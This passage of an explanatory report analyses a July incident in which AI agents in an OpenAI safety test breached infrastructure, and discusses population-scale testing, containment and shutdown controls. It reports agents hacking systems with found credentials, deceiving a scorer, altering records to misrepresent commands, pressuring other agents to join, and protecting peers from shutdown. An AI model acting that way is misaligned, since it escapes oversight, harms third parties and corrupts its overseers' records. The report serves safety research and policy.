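The last step is the strictest, because a clean result proves less than it seems to. Suppose that a group fails the safety test whenever it succeeds in adding agents, and that 30 runs produce no such failure. The highest failure rate *f* that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

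(1 − *f*)³⁰ = 0.05

which gives *f* ≈ 9.5%. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 10%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the testers would need about 300 clean runs.

The table applies the plan to Crawley and Tanaka's example, in which a population grows if more than 20% of its attempts succeed. The third column shows the expected number of successes, rounded.

| Agents | True success rate | Successes in 30 runs | Highest rate this leaves open, at 95% confidence |
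|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 2 | 19.5% |
| 16 | 10% | 3 | 24% |
| 64 | 14% | 4 | 28% |
| 256 | 18% | 5 | 32% |

A developer that considered only the measured rates, which were below 20% at every size, might conclude that the agents were safe. It would then be in danger as soon as it deployed more than 463 agents. A developer that followed the fifth step would stop at 16 agents, because three successes in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate of 24%. It could do more runs at that size, strengthen its defences, or deploy fewer agents.

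The test itself could also go wrong, since the July incident happened during a safety test. OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw does not let an agent escape.

### Cost, extrapolation and behaviour under test

Running each of the five group sizes 30 times takes about 10,000 agents, three quarters of them in the groups of 256. Adding mixed groups and tests that remove each of four supplies brings the total to about 100,000. Limiting the supply-removal tests to groups of at most 64 agents would reduce the total to about 41,000.

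Analysing the results could cost more than running the tests. METR used about USD 400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse its 1,300 transcripts. At that rate, about USD 300 each, 100,000 transcripts would cost USD 30 million. The figure should be lower in practice, because most tests would be shorter than the July runs, some of which lasted for days. Crawley and Tanaka accept that large tests are expensive but think leading developers should still run them before deploying populations of a new size.

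Extrapolating from small groups, though cheaper than testing large ones, can be unreliable because several curves can fit the same few points and then diverge. Crawley and Tanaka warn against extrapolating from their own three-point fits, and OpenAI did not publish how many trials lay behind the results they used. Even a test close to the threshold may not show which side of it a group is on. In the example, groups of 256 succeed 18.3% of the time, just below the 20% needed for growth. A laboratory would need about 1,400 runs, using more than 350,000 agents in all, to have an even chance of showing that the rate was below 20%. Keeping a wide margin is therefore more practical than locating the threshold exactly.

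Agents may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. The July agents had none of OpenAI's usual safeguards, because the test was meant to measure their full ability. With the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use, the tendency to break into infrastructure in the same test could fall by a factor of more than 100. These were preliminary experiments by the company responsible, but they suggest that the risk from ordinary use is lower than the incident implies. A reassuring test with the safeguards on is weak evidence about agents that run without them, so developers need to test agents both with and without safeguards.

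The agents were thinking about the test, which is a harder problem. They spent days trying to deceive a scorer, and about 7% of those METR examined had altered their records to misrepresent a command or its output. The alterations METR found were small trials of the technique, but they show why testers should keep records where the agents cannot reach them.

### Dependence as a means of control

People and suppliers have a way to stop an agent that relies on them, and the July attack shows how well this can work. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. By then, all eleven that METR's analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest. One agent that lost access took this for a temporary fault and decided to wait.

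But OpenAI does not seem to have used this control deliberately. It noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. The ability to switch off a population is of little use if nobody knows there is a problem.

Much also depends on whether the agents can replace a supplier. Suppose that each of three suppliers has a 90% chance of cutting off a dangerous population in time, independently of the others:

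| What the agents need | Chance of stopping them |
|---|---|
| All three suppliers | 99.9% |
| One particular supplier | 90% |
| Any one of the three | 73% |

Backup suppliers keep a useful agent running during outages, but they can also keep a harmful agent running when people try to stop it. A developer can have both reliability and control if it decides which backups an agent may use and can withdraw them all at once. The July agents had started to escape this kind of control by using login details they had found online and a machine rented by another company's customer. Requiring a check before agents replicate would add another point of control, but all such points would disappear if AI systems became self-sufficient.

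Reliance on other agents has more mixed effects. It can make a population easier to break up, because people only have to push it below its critical size. If each agent could multiply alone, they would have to remove almost every one. But an agent that needs its partners also has a reason to keep them running. Yujin Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that leading models sometimes act to protect other models from being shut down.

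In July, however, the agents were often more protective of the project than of one another. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part in experiments that would probably end their chances of passing. Other agents refused to join, including one that called the project "clearly infrastructure hacking", according to War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*.

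Dependence may not be the main cause of this loyalty either. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool and thinks they carried the habit over to unapproved channels. If so, developers can reduce the loyalty through training while still letting agents rely on one another for legitimate work.

Depending on outside suppliers is safer for control than depending on other agents, provided that somebody is watching and the agents cannot arrange replacements themselves. Dependence on other agents may help contain a population, but relying on it is risky because it can also give the agents a shared interest in avoiding shutdown.

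### What developers and governments have promised

OpenAI's plan after the incident focuses on detecting and stopping problems. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. It is also developing tools to halt every test of a given kind at once. Unauthorised coordination between agents will become a reason to escalate an incident, and OpenAI says it will expand training and evaluation for interactions among agents.

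OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their intentions openly in their reasoning, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. The plan does not include tests at increasing population sizes.

IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei wants the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Crawley and Tanaka propose population pacing in addition to this.

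On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to track their failures. They also urged every organisation that develops, tests or uses such systems to adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026), an opinion piece, says governments are unlikely to agree on standards quickly and suggests that large customers write them into contracts. Suppliers would have to provide results from independent tests that match the intended use, and customers could suspend a system while a problem is fixed. Insurers could make similar demands, as they did when they required companies to use multi-factor authentication.

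The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves as a possible risk. But the Act regulates models, and it does not specify how many agents a developer must test together before deploying a large population of them.
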